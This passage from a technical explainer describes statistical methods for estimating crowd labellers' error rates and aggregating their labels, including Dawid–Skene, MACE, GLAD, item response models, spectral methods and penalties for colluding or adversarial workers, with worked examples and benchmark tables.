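The product is odds of 1.45, or a probability of 0.59, so one round is enough to correct the majority's mistake. The inverting labeller's 0 contributed to the correction because it now counts as evidence for 1. A second round raises the probability to 0.86, and further rounds bring the probability of the true label close to 1 for all eight passages. The next table shows how the error rates change.

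| Labeller | First estimate: sensitivity, specificity | Final estimate: sensitivity, specificity | Final sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.75, 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Honest 2 | 0.56, 0.77 | 0.75, 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Honest 3 | 0.78, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Random | 0.56, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Inverting | 0.28, 0.55 | 0.00, 0.25 | −0.75 |

### From a confusion matrix to a verdict

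The last column is the basis of a spammer score from Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*. They define a spammer as someone whose answers have the same probabilities whatever the truth is. In a confusion matrix, this means that all the rows are equal. With two-way labels it means that sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, and the score is

*S* = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

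A spammer scores 0 and a perfect labeller scores 1. Spammers include labellers who toss a coin. They also include labellers who always give the same answer, whom the leave-one-out score misses. For example, someone who always answers "no disorder" has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, and so scores 0. For *K* possible labels, Raykar and Yu add up the squared differences between the entries of every pair of rows, then divide by *K*(*K* − 1) to keep the result between 0 and 1.

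Squaring gives the honest and inverting labellers in the example the same score, 0.56. Raykar and Yu intended this, because you can reverse an inverter's labels once you spot the pattern. You can tell the two apart by the sign before squaring.

Plain accuracy would be a worse guide. Ipeirotis (2011), in the talk *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, describes workers who rated websites for advertisers on a scale from G (general audience) to X (pornography). One worker marked 99.9% of the G sites and 99.2% of the X sites as G. If 85% of sites are G and the rest are X, a worker who marks everything G is wrong 15% of the time, while a careful worker who gets 80% of each kind right is wrong 20% of the time and looks worse. Raykar and Yu's score ranks them correctly, with 0 for the first and 0.36 for the second.

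Judging labellers by accuracy can also exclude useful ones. Ipeirotis gives the error rates of the chief executive of AdSafe, an advertising company, who rated sites more strictly than the guidelines did. The executive marked 80% of the G sites as PG (parental guidance suggested) and every PG site as R (restricted), but labelled all the R and X sites correctly. If 85% of sites are G and PG, R and X make up 5% each, the executive mislabels 73% of them.

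Translating the executive's labels back can correct nearly all of these errors. Every site marked PG is actually G, and every site marked G or X is labelled correctly. Only R is ambiguous, because half the sites marked R are PG and half are R. After translation, only 5% of sites are still mislabelled. *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang, 2010) uses "bias" for the errors that translation can fix and "true error rate" for the rate of error that remains. It criticises existing techniques for misjudging workers by failing to separate the two.

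Their score converts each label into probabilities for the true class and calculates the expected misclassification cost from them. If all mistakes have the same cost, the expected cost of a label is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This is 0 when the true class is certain and 0.5 when two classes are equally likely. The quality score is 1 minus the ratio of the worker's average cost to a spammer's. With the frequencies above, the executive's average cost is 0.05 and a spammer's is 0.27, so the executive's quality score is about 0.81. Raykar and Yu's score for the same matrix is 0.75.

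Raykar and Yu's score does not depend on how common each class is, so it measures a worker's general ability to tell the classes apart. The score from Ipeirotis and colleagues does depend on class frequencies, and it can count some errors as worse than others, such as treating letting a pornographic site through as worse than blocking a harmless one. That makes it the better choice for judging how useful a worker's labels are for a particular job.

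What to do with someone's labels follows from the matrix:

| Matrix | Likely labeller | Treatment of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| High values on the diagonal | Honest but noisy | Keep, weighted by accuracy |
| All rows equal | Random or constant | Discard |
| Two-way labels, sum below 1 | Inverting | Reverse |
| Errors concentrated in particular cells | Biased | Translate back |

The E-step already does all of this when it weights each label. Acting on the table by hand matters mostly when a team wants to take a simple vote afterwards or has to decide whom to rehire.

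Ipeirotis argues against using a single cut-off to set pay, because it drives away people who are mediocre but useful and gives good workers no reason to do better than the threshold. The alternative is to calculate how many people with a given matrix it would take to reach the required quality, and to pay each accordingly. If it takes three such people to match one good worker, each would earn about a third of the full rate.

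### Spamming habits and difficult items

A full confusion matrix can describe almost any pattern of errors, but it takes many labels to estimate. MACE, which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses a simpler account of how people misbehave. On each item, the labeller either gives the correct label or stops trying and answers from a personal habit, such as "always neither" or "any of the three at random". The probability of answering *l* when the truth is *c* is

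*M*<sub>j</sub>(*c*, *l*) = τ<sub>j</sub> × [1 if *l* = *c*, otherwise 0] + (1 − τ<sub>j</sub>) × *h*<sub>j</sub>(*l*),

where τ<sub>j</sub> is the probability that person *j* is trying and *h*<sub>j</sub> is the habit. For a ten-way question, each labeller now needs 10 numbers instead of 90.

The value of τ works as a spammer score by itself. If you put this matrix into Raykar and Yu's formula, the habit cancels out between rows and the result is exactly τ². However, MACE is too simple to represent an inverting labeller. With two-way labels, τ equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is negative for an inverting labeller, but τ is a probability and cannot be negative. For the inverting labeller in the worked example, MACE can at best set τ to 0 and discard labels that Dawid–Skene would have reversed. It also can't describe the AdSafe executive, whose mistakes depend on the kind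 of site.

MACE treats any answer other than the single true label as a lapse. *GPM* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2020) also models each answer as either serious or habitual, but it represents the truth as a distribution over labels. A film might be 60% "good" and 40% "bad", so someone who answers "bad" may still be answering seriously. The model treats a near-even split as the sign of a difficult item. It classes a labeller as a spammer when their estimated probability of answering seriously is below one half.

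Neither Dawid–Skene nor MACE allows for some items being harder than others. GLAD, from Whitehill and colleagues in 2009, gives each labeller an ability θ<sub>j</sub> and each item a positive number *d*<sub>i</sub> that is larger for easier items. The probability of a correct label is

σ(θ<sub>j</sub> × *d*<sub>i</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

A labeller with an ability of 1.39 is right 80% of the time when *d* is 1, 94% when it is 2, and 59% when it is 0.25. An inverting labeller has a negative ability and does the most damage on easy items. With an ability of −1.39, such a labeller is right only 6% of the time when *d* is 2. An item's difficulty never moves a labeller's probability of being right across 50%. Li and colleagues report that other researchers have objected to this for questions with many possible answers, since someone guessing among ten is right 10% of the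 time.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, subtracts an item's difficulty from the labeller's ability. In its simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>i</sub>), where σ is the logistic function, θ<sub>j</sub> is the labeller's ability and β<sub>i</sub> is the item's difficulty. A labeller with an ability of 1.4 is right only 35% of the time on an item with a difficulty of 2, which is worse than chance when there are two labels. The model can therefore represent trick questions, such as a sarcastic comment that most people take literally. Fuller versions add a parameter for how sharply an item separates good labellers from bad ones, and another for the chance of guessing correctly.

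Item response models usually take the correct answers as known, because exams come with an answer key. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its procedure starts from the majority vote and alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the abilities and difficulties, much as EM does. It also introduces a model in which each labeller has a pattern of confusions as well as an ability, and each item has a difficulty.

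### How the models compare on real labels

Wullschleger and colleagues ran these methods on six datasets for which experts had confirmed the correct labels, and hid those labels from the methods. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missing members of a class and wrongly adding items to it. The combined model shown is the version that treats difficulty most simply.

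| Dataset | Possible labels | Labels per item | Average labels per person | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | MACE | GLAD | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim (lookalike animals) | 15 | 5 | 2,603 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 84.6 |
| MusicGenres (song clips) | 10 | 4 | 67 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| SentimentPolarity (film reviews) | 2 | 6 | 137 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
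| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 2 | 10 | 34 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR10H (small photographs) | 10 | 51 | 200 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR10N (small photographs) | 10 | 3 | 201 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 91.5 |

Modelling the labellers clearly helps on the first three datasets, where every model beats majority vote. The gains on RTE are small enough to be due to chance, and with 51 labels per photograph, majority vote leaves almost no errors to correct. Item-response models came first on four of the six datasets, but usually by a fraction of a point, so which model you use matters less than using one instead of majority vote.

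The exceptions are consistent with the models' assumptions. On Dopanim, where people confuse particular pairs of similar species, the two models with confusion matrices scored about two points higher than MACE and GLAD. Twenty people supplied thousands of labels each, which was plenty of data for estimating the matrices. On MusicGenres, with only 67 labels per person, MACE did better than Dawid–Skene, which has more parameters to estimate for each person.

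The researchers then replaced all the labels of up to half the Dopanim labellers with random ones. A few random labellers did little harm to any method, including majority vote, but the models' advantage over majority vote grew as the number of random labellers rose. Dawid–Skene did better than the item-response models when there were few random labellers and worse when there were many. The experiment doesn't test how the methods handle labellers who invert their labels, because the replacements were drawn uniformly from the 15 possible labels.

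These scores measure the recovered labels, but someone looking for bad labellers needs good estimates of error rates. Wullschleger and colleagues used their models to infer labellers' abilities with and without the answer key. The two sets of estimates matched closely on every dataset except CIFAR10N, the one with three labels per item. Estimates of item difficulty were less consistent.

Ghosh and colleagues checked this more directly, using AI systems as the labellers. They fitted Dawid–Skene to labels for images and videos and compared each system's estimated accuracy with its true accuracy. The estimate was 58.6% for a simulated labeller that was right 60% of the time, and 6.5% for a very weak video model that was right 5.8% of the time. But the estimate was too high for 17 of the 19 labellers. The largest overestimate was on a set of everyday photographs, where GPT-4.1 Mini's estimated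 accuracy was 87.4% and its true accuracy was 75.9%.

Three of the four labellers on those photographs were OpenAI models. Shared mistakes would explain the inflated figures, though Ghosh and colleagues did not test for them. The ranking of the four systems was still correct.

### Where the estimates go wrong

EM's result depends on its starting guess. The worked example started from the share of votes, but many implementations start by treating the majority vote as certain. On the same eight passages, Honest 2 agrees with the majority every time, so with this start the first M-step gives Honest 2 a sensitivity and specificity of exactly 1. The other labellers can then never outvote Honest 2, so the E-step reproduces the majority vote and EM stops with passage 4 still wrong. The correct solution makes the observed labels about five times as probable. Running EM from several starting points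 and keeping the result with the highest likelihood would have found it.

Starting with equal class probabilities for every item is no safer, because the M-step then gives every labeller a matrix with equal rows. Every labeller looks like a spammer whose labels carry no evidence, so the next E-step returns the same equal probabilities. Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*, point out that Dawid and Skene's method never leaves this point. Ghosh and colleagues avoid it by initially assuming that every labeller is right a fixed percentage of the time. Any such start assumes that most labellers are usually right, which the labels alone cannot confirm because a solution with the classes swapped fits them equally well.

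Error rates estimated from only a few labels per person are unreliable even when the true labels are known. Suppose you knew the true labels, half of them 1 and half 0, and flagged anyone whose sensitivity and specificity added up to less than 1.3. After 20 labels each, you would miss 13% of people who label by coin toss and wrongly flag 3% of people who are right 80% of the time. After 100 labels, both figures would be below 0.2%. Workers on RTE averaged 34 labels each, but a few prolific workers raise that average, so many people did far fewer.

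More possible labels make this worse. On CIFAR10N, each person gave about 200 labels, or 20 per class, and Dawid–Skene has to estimate 90 numbers for each person from these. It was slightly less accurate than majority vote, and its probabilities were worse than the raw vote shares, with a Brier score (average squared error, where lower is better) of 0.171 against 0.164. GLAD, which estimates only one number per person and one per item, scored 0.131.

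Rare classes lead to the same overconfidence. In Dawid and Skene's data, hardly any patients belonged in category 4, and the anaesthetists agreed unanimously on only one of them. Patient 36 received four grades of 3 and three grades of 4, counting repeat assessments by one anaesthetist, yet the model gave category 4 a probability of 100%. Zhao and colleagues think such certainty is implausible when so little data supports the error rates for that category. Their variant of the method gives category 3 a probability of 73%. The patient's true category is unknown, so this doesn't prove their variant is better, but they are surely right that seven divided grades don't justify certainty. Raykar and Yu's score is also vulnerable to rare classes, because it gives the row for a rare class as much influence as any other.

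As with the leave-one-out score, labellers can look unreliable under this model because their items were hard. For example, two equally skilled labellers might each be right on 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. If four in five of the first labeller's items are easy and four in five of the second's are hard, the first is right 88% of the time and the second 67%. With two classes, and the same error rate on each class, their spammer scores are 0.58 and 0.12, a fivefold difference that comes entirely from which items they received.

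In Zhao and colleagues' second example, five neuropathologists sorted the brain tumours of 172 patients into four categories. One category was a catch-all for aggressive tumours that fitted neither of the two main types, and the specialists recognised it only an estimated 30% to 58% of the time. When every expert does badly on the same category, the cause is more likely to be the category than the experts. A crowd worker who happened to receive many such cases could also score badly, but would have no colleagues with equally poor figures to show that the category was hard.

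GLAD and the item-response models are meant to separate item difficulty from labeller ability, but they must estimate each item's difficulty from the few labels it received. If three people label an item and one disagrees, either the item is hard or that person made a mistake. Only that person's record on other items can help determine which, so the models work best when each person labels many items and each item goes to many people.

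## What the agreement between pairs of labellers reveals

EM can converge on the wrong error rates if it starts from a poor guess. When there are only two possible labels, you can calculate each labeller's accuracy without a starting guess, directly from how often pairs of labellers agree.

The two labels are +1 and −1, and a labeller's reliability *r* is twice their accuracy minus 1. Reliability is 1 for a perfect labeller, 0 for one who guesses at random, and −1 for one who always gives the wrong label.

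Now take an item that two people have labelled and multiply their labels. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so its average over many items is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. Each person's label is also the true label multiplied by +1 if they were right or by −1 if they were wrong. The true label therefore appears twice in the product and cancels out, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. All that remains is whether each person was right. If they err independently, the expected product is

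E[*y*<sub>i</sub> × *y*<sub>j</sub>] = *r*<sub>i</sub> × *r*<sub>j</sub>.

*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) uses this rule when both true labels are equally common. *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2019) derives it for any class balance. Both papers assume that each labeller is equally accurate on the two classes.

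Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 60%. Dee tosses a coin, and Eve is right 20% of the time. The table shows the expected product for each pair, with reliabilities in brackets.

| | Ana (0.8) | Ben (0.6) | Cal (0.2) | Dee (0) | Eve (−0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Ben | 0.48 | – | 0.12 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Cal | 0.16 | 0.12 | – | 0 | −0.12 |
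| Dee | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Eve | −0.48 | −0.36 | −0.12 | 0 | – |

Ana and Ben, for example, agree on 74% of items and disagree on 26%, a difference of 0.48. In the table of these differences, every row is a multiple of the same list of reliabilities. Ana's row is the list times 0.8, and Ben's is the list times 0.6. Such a table has rank one. The diagonal breaks this pattern because everyone agrees perfectly with themselves, and colluders break it because their errors are not independent.

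### Recovering a reliability from three labellers

A single pair is not enough. Ana and Ben's 0.48 could come from reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, but also from 0.96 and 0.5. A third person removes the doubt. Writing *C*<sub>AB</sub> for the average product of Ana's and Ben's labels, and so on, Bonald and Combes use the formula

*r*<sub>A</sub>² = *C*<sub>AB</sub> × *C*<sub>AC</sub> / *C*<sub>BC</sub>.

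The top of the fraction contains Ana's reliability twice and Ben's and Cal's once each, and dividing by *C*<sub>BC</sub> removes Ben and Cal. Here it gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. Ana's reliability is the square root, 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. Exchanging the roles gives 0.6 for Ben and 0.2 for Cal. (The square root could also be negative, a problem discussed at the end of this section.)

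If Dee takes Cal's place, the formula divides zero by zero. In real data, chance would make these entries small numbers instead of exact zeros. For example, if Dee happens to agree with Ana on 53 of 100 items and with Ben on 51, the entries are 0.06 and 0.02. Ana's estimated reliability is then √(0.48 × 0.06 / 0.02) = 1.2, which is impossible. Swapping the two counts would give an estimate of 0.4.

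Dee's own estimate divides by Ana and Ben's 0.48 and comes out at 0.05, close to the correct value of 0. You can therefore use two good labellers to detect a random one, but you can't use a random labeller to measure anyone else.

Bonald and Combes avoid the problem by measuring each person against the pair of others whose average product is furthest from zero. An inverting labeller is as useful for this purpose as an honest one. For Ana, the pair is Ben and Eve, and the formula again gives 0.48 × (−0.48) / (−0.36) = 0.64.

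*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies the formula to every possible group of three and takes the mean or median of the results. Its labels came mostly from simple programs, and from crowd workers in one dataset. Using a single random group for each labeller instead lowered performance by 23.8 points on average.

### Using the whole table

Spectral methods fit all the pairs at once by looking for the list of numbers whose products best reproduce the table. This list is proportional to the table's leading eigenvector, which standard software can calculate. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013), Parisi, Strino and colleagues first replace the table's diagonal with estimates of each labeller's squared reliability. They get these estimates by taking logarithms, which turns the products into sums, and solving the resulting linear equations.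 Sorting the eigenvector's entries then ranks the labellers.

They tested the ranking on 100 simulated classifiers that labelled 600 items, with accuracies spread evenly between 30% and 80%. The most accurate classifier had the largest entry in at least 80% of runs, and its entry was among the five largest in over 99%. Even with an answer key, 600 items would not always be enough to identify the best of 100 classifiers.

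The entries can also serve as weights in a vote. These weights are nearly ideal when every labeller's accuracy is close to chance, but they give too little influence to a labeller who is much better than the rest. With these weights, Ana's label would count four times as much as Cal's. The ideal weights, which are the log odds of being right, would make it count 5.4 times as much.

### Unbalanced classes

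Multiplying raw labels can be badly misleading when people are more accurate on one class than on the other. Two people who answer "no disorder" every time agree on every item, so the product rule would make both look perfectly reliable. Subtracting each person's average label before multiplying corrects this and turns the average product into a covariance. A constant labeller's labels all equal their average, so their covariance with every other labeller is zero, as a random labeller's would be.

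Let *b* be the share of items whose true label is +1 minus the share whose true label is −1, and let *s* be a person's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the quantity that Raykar and Yu square to get their spammer score. Parisi and colleagues show that the covariance between two labellers is

Cov(*y*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>j</sub>) = (1 − *b*²) × *s*<sub>i</sub> × *s*<sub>j</sub>.

The table is still rank one, and the extra factor doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every pair, but it does weaken the evidence. If nine in ten patients don't have the disorder, *b* is −0.8 and the factor is 0.36. Ana and Ben's covariance then falls from 0.48 to 0.17, while the chance variation in it falls by only about a tenth.

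Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, go further and recover sensitivity and specificity separately. They combine a person's average label *m* with *v* = √(1 − *b*²) × *s*, which comes from the covariances:

sensitivity = ½ × [1 + *m* + *v* × √((1 − *b*)/(1 + *b*))]

specificity = ½ × [1 − *m* + *v* × √((1 + *b*)/(1 − *b*))]

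For example, when one patient in ten has the disorder, a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 answers +1 on 16% of passages, so *m* is −0.68, and *v* is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The two square roots are 3 and 1/3. The sensitivity comes out as ½ × (1 − 0.68 + 1.08) = 0.7, and the specificity as ½ × (1 + 0.68 + 0.12) = 0.9.

An error of 0.06 in *v* would change the estimated sensitivity by nine percentage points but the estimated specificity by only one. Estimates of how often someone misses a rare disorder are therefore much less reliable than estimates of how often they raise a false alarm.

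These formulas require *b*. Doctors may know how common a disorder is, but often *b* is unknown, and it can't be estimated from pairs of labellers alone. Jaffe and colleagues give two ways to estimate it. One subtracts each person's average from their labels, then uses the average product of three people's results. The other tries many values of *b*, calculates everyone's error rates for each, and keeps the value that makes the observed labels most probable. The second was more accurate in their simulations, but it requires all the labellers to err independently, whereas the first requires this only within every group of three.

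### More than two possible labels

The product rule extends to *K* possible labels if each person is equally accurate on every class and equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. Ma and colleagues define reliability as (*K* × accuracy − 1)/(*K* − 1), which is again 0 for someone guessing at random.

Full confusion matrices are harder to estimate. Jaffe and colleagues split the task into two-way questions, such as "is this a G site or not?". This gives the class frequencies and the probability that each person labels each class correctly, but they prove that pairwise statistics from such questions cannot, in general, determine which wrong answers people give. In *Learning from Unequally Reliable Blind Ensembles of Classifiers*, Traganitis, Pagès-Zamora and Giannakis fit whole matrices to more detailed pairwise statistics, assuming known class frequencies. They argue that three labellers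 are enough because the equations then outnumber the unknowns, but that doesn't guarantee a single solution.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, use three-way statistics instead. They divide the labellers into three groups, average the labels within each group, and treat each group as one labeller. How these groups label the same items determines the class frequencies and each group's average confusion matrix. Comparing a labeller with a group they don't belong to then gives that labeller's confusion matrix, and EM refines the result.

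Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough labellers and items, one round of EM from this start recovers every true label with high probability. On five real datasets, though, using this start instead of majority vote made little difference. For bird species, 10.1% of the final labels were wrong, compared with 11.1% when EM started from majority vote and 24.1% for majority vote alone. For the relevance of web search results, the error rates were 15.9%, 15.7% and 26.9%, in the same order.

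Parisi and colleagues had 33 machine-learning programs label 17 datasets, and found larger benefits in some of them. The median result was never worse when EM started from their spectral weighted vote than when it started from majority vote. The weighted vote helped most when many of the programs were barely better than chance, or worse. A spectral start is therefore most useful when there is reason to distrust the majority vote.

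### How many labels these methods need

If Ana, Ben and Cal have all labelled the same 1,000 items, the formula's estimate of Ana's accuracy will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. The typical error would be 1.7 points if Cal were as accurate as Ben, and about 1 point with an answer key. Using Cal instead of a third labeller as accurate as Ben therefore requires about eight times as many items for the same precision.

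Bonald and Combes give a general rule. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of items their method needs grows in proportion to

1 / (α² × *a*⁴ × ε²),

where α is the share of the items that each person labels and ε is the largest acceptable error in anyone's reliability. The remaining term, *a*, measures how reliable the best available pair of other labellers is, for whichever person has the weakest such pair. Halving the acceptable error takes four times as many items, and halving *a* takes sixteen times as many. If each person labels half as large a share of the items, you again need four times as many, because any two people have only a quarter as much overlap. They prove that no other method can do much better in the hardest cases.

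Crowd workers often label few or no items in common. Suppose four people form a ring, each sharing items only with their two neighbours. If you multiply the reliabilities of one opposite pair by 1.1 and divide those of the other pair by 1.1, the product of any two neighbours' reliabilities stays the same, so no amount of data can show which set of reliabilities is correct. Ma and colleagues prove that recovering the reliabilities requires a loop with an odd number of people, such as a triangle, where each link is a pair who share items. You can then work outwards from the loop to everyone connected to it, except those connected only through random labellers, whose links carry no information.

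Results on real crowds are mixed. Bonald and Combes compared their method with majority vote on six datasets. They first removed anyone who had given fewer than 10 labels, because otherwise none of the algorithms they tested could consistently match majority vote. Compared with majority vote, their method reduced the error rate from 24% to 18% on bird images that all 39 people had labelled, and from 14% to 3% on web search results, but raised it from 10% to 38% on the RTE dataset. On the other three datasets, the two methods' error rates were within two percentage points of each other.

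Small overlaps may explain the failure on RTE. Two labellers who toss coins to label the same three items will agree on all three or disagree on all three a quarter of the time. Their average product is then 1 or −1, and a method that selects the strongest pair will choose them. Ma and colleagues reduce this risk by weighting each pair by the number of items they share.

### Honest majority or inverting majority?

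The formula gives the square of each reliability, so it doesn't determine the sign. In the table, Ana's entries with Ben and Cal are positive and her entry with Eve is negative, so Ana, Ben and Cal are on one side and Eve is on the other, but you can't tell from this which side is right.

Suppose that every true label were the opposite of what you think, and that Ana were right 10% of the time, Ben 20%, Cal 40% and Eve 80%. Each observed label is the true label multiplied by +1 if the person was right and −1 if not. Reversing both the true label and the multiplier leaves the observed label unchanged. Ma and colleagues point out that the observed labels are equally probable under the original and reversed accounts. Every pattern in the data, including those among pairs and groups of three, is equally probable under both, so collecting more labels doesn't help. The same ambiguity affects EM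 and the leave-one-out score.

Agreement between labellers can't show which of two opposing sides is right, so an assumption from outside the data is needed. Bonald and Combes assume that the reliabilities add up to more than zero, meaning that labellers are better than chance on average. Parisi and colleagues and Jaffe and colleagues assume that most labellers are better than chance. These assumptions can give opposite answers. If three people are right 60% of the time and two saboteurs are right 10% of the time, most labellers are better than chance, but their reliabilities (0.2 for each of the three and −0.8 for each saboteur) add up to −1. Someone who assumed a positive sum would side with the saboteurs. Either assumption also has to hold separately within each group of labellers who share no items with the rest.

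One trusted labeller is enough to replace these assumptions. If you know that Ana is better than chance, the signs in her row show which other labellers are too. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) sorts labellers into two groups, then uses either a trusted labeller or an assumed honest majority to decide which group is honest. With a trusted labeller, the method can in principle work even when adversaries outnumber honest labellers.

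Someone who knows which class is rarer can also tell whether the labellers have swapped the two labels. If all the labellers had misread the instructions and thought that 1 meant "healthy", most passages would have the label 1, and a doctor who knew that the disorder was rare would notice the mistake.

A few gold questions can also show which account is correct. The two accounts imply opposite answers to every question, so you can keep whichever one matches the gold answers. With the five people in the table, the best weighted vote is right about 93% of the time. A single gold question that all five answer would therefore identify the correct account with a probability of about 93%, and the majority result from three such questions would raise that to over 98%. Judging a single labeller by gold questions alone takes far more questions.

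## Adversaries who coordinate or follow no fixed error rate

The methods described so far treat agreement beyond chance as evidence about the truth, but colluders can produce agreement by copying one another. A few colluders can receive perfect scores while the honest labellers appear to be guessing at random.

Suppose Fay and Gus are honest and right 80% of the time on two equally common labels, while Hal, Ivy and Jo all submit the same random list of answers. The table shows the average product of each pair's labels, which is 1 for two people who always agree and 0 for two who agree half the time.

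| | Fay | Gus | Hal | Ivy | Jo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | – | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gus | 0.36 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Ivy | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Jo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |

The three-labeller formula gives Hal a squared reliability of 1 × 1 / 1 = 1, the value for a perfect labeller. Bonald and Combes's rule is to use the strongest other pair, which for Fay is two of the copiers. The formula then gives Fay 0 × 0 / 1 = 0, the value for someone guessing.

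The leave-one-out score fails in the same way. Once the model treats the copied list as the truth, it predicts each copier's labels perfectly, so each copier scores 0 over 100 items. Fay and Gus each score 69, the same as the random labeller in the earlier example.

Running EM from several starting points and keeping the most likely solution doesn't help here, because the wrong solution has the higher likelihood. It makes the observed labels nearly four times as probable per item as the correct solution does, and this ratio compounds across items. Two copiers can be enough to cause this. If the other labellers are honest and right 80% of the time, there must be at least seven of them for the correct solution to fit better than the one that treats the copiers as perfect.

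### Penalties for conflicts

One approach is to look for people whose labels cause unusual amounts of conflict, without modelling the adversaries. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, propose two ways to do this for binary labels. They define an adversary as anyone whose labels don't follow the same kind of random-error model as the honest majority's, including people who give every item the same label.

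Their "soft" penalty considers only items that received both labels. On each of these items, a labeller's penalty is 1 divided by the number of people who gave the same answer, including the labeller. If four people answer 1 and one answers 0, the four get 0.25 each and the dissenter gets 1. A labeller's final score is their average penalty over the disputed items they labelled.

This is safer than flagging everyone who always gives the same answer, because some honest workers may have received only items whose true label is 1. They receive no penalty if nobody disagreed with them. Constant answers are common enough for this to matter. About 30% of workers in one of the researchers' real datasets, 17% in another and 9% in a third gave every item the same label.

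The soft penalty catches constant labellers only if their answer is wrong often enough. Suppose each item gets five labels, 80% of labellers are honest and right 90% of the time on average, and the other 20% always answer 1. By the researchers' formula, the constant labellers receive a higher expected penalty than the honest ones if fewer than about 81% of items truly have the label 1, and a lower one if more do.

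Colluders can defeat the soft penalty even when they are a tiny share of the workforce. In one hypothetical case, 100 honest people who never make mistakes label 1,000 items between them, with three honest labels per item. Five adversaries label all 1,000 items and always give the wrong answer. The adversaries are less than 5% of the people but supply 5,000 of the 8,000 labels. On every item, each honest labeller receives a penalty of 1/3 and each adversary only 1/5, so removing the five people with the highest penalties removes five honest people.

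The "hard" penalty corrects this by accounting for how many items each labeller has labelled. On each disputed item, one labeller from each side receives a full penalty of 1. The algorithm chooses these labellers to spread the penalties as evenly as possible, by minimising the sum of *d*(*d* + 1)/2 over all labellers, where *d* is the number of penalties a labeller receives.

In the example, the 100 honest labellers receive 1,000 penalties in total, or about 10 each if the items are spread evenly. The five adversaries also receive 1,000 in total, or 200 each. You can also use these totals to choose each item's label. Compare the two people penalised on that item and accept the answer of the one with the lower total, which in this example is always the right answer.

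Jagabathula and colleagues prove that adversaries can do only limited damage even if they see everyone else's labels before choosing their own. When honest labellers are always right, *k* adversaries can spoil no more items than the sum of the 2*k* largest penalty totals the honest labellers would have without them. With five adversaries and totals of 10, they can spoil at most 100 of the 1,000 items. The limit is looser if some honest labellers make mistakes. No method that uses only the labels can prevent all such damage, because adversaries can sometimes make themselves indistinguishable from an equal number of honest labellers.

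The hard penalty also counts against honest labellers who do a lot of work. The researchers found that it generally worked better than the soft penalty when the adversaries were prolific, and worse when they weren't.

### How well the penalties work

*Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (2014), the first version of this work, simulated 100 labellers, about 30 of them adversaries, and removed the 15 with the highest penalties. Depending on the adversaries' behaviour, 59% to 93% of those removed were adversaries, compared with about 30% under random removal. Majority vote then made 8% to 26% fewer errors.

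Removing labellers sometimes made the results less accurate. When the adversaries were prolific and always wrong, EM made 49% more errors after the removal, because it had been reversing their labels to get useful information and no longer had those labels.

The 2017 simulations gave a precision of 70% to 94% when removing 10 of 100 people, but removing people at random would have scored roughly 50%. That baseline is high because a removal counted as correct if the person was either an adversary or an honest labeller who was right less than 85% of the time, and the honest labellers' accuracies were spread evenly from 80% to 100%.

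The researchers also tried the penalties on five real datasets. The table shows the percentage of items that majority vote and EM labelled correctly, before and after removing up to 10 workers.

| Dataset | Majority vote | With soft penalty | With hard penalty | EM | EM with hard penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| Order of events | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
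| Document relevance, first set | 74.3 | 75.4 | 80.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Document relevance, second set | 64.2 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69.6 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 71.7 |

The hard penalty helped most where the original labels were poor. On the tweets, majority vote's entire gain came from removing a single worker. However, the table shows the best results from removing between 1 and 10 workers, and choosing the best number requires the true labels, so a team without them should expect smaller gains. Across all the numbers tried, the hard penalty matched or improved the original accuracy in 70% of cases and lowered it in the other 30%.

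### Colluders just short of a majority

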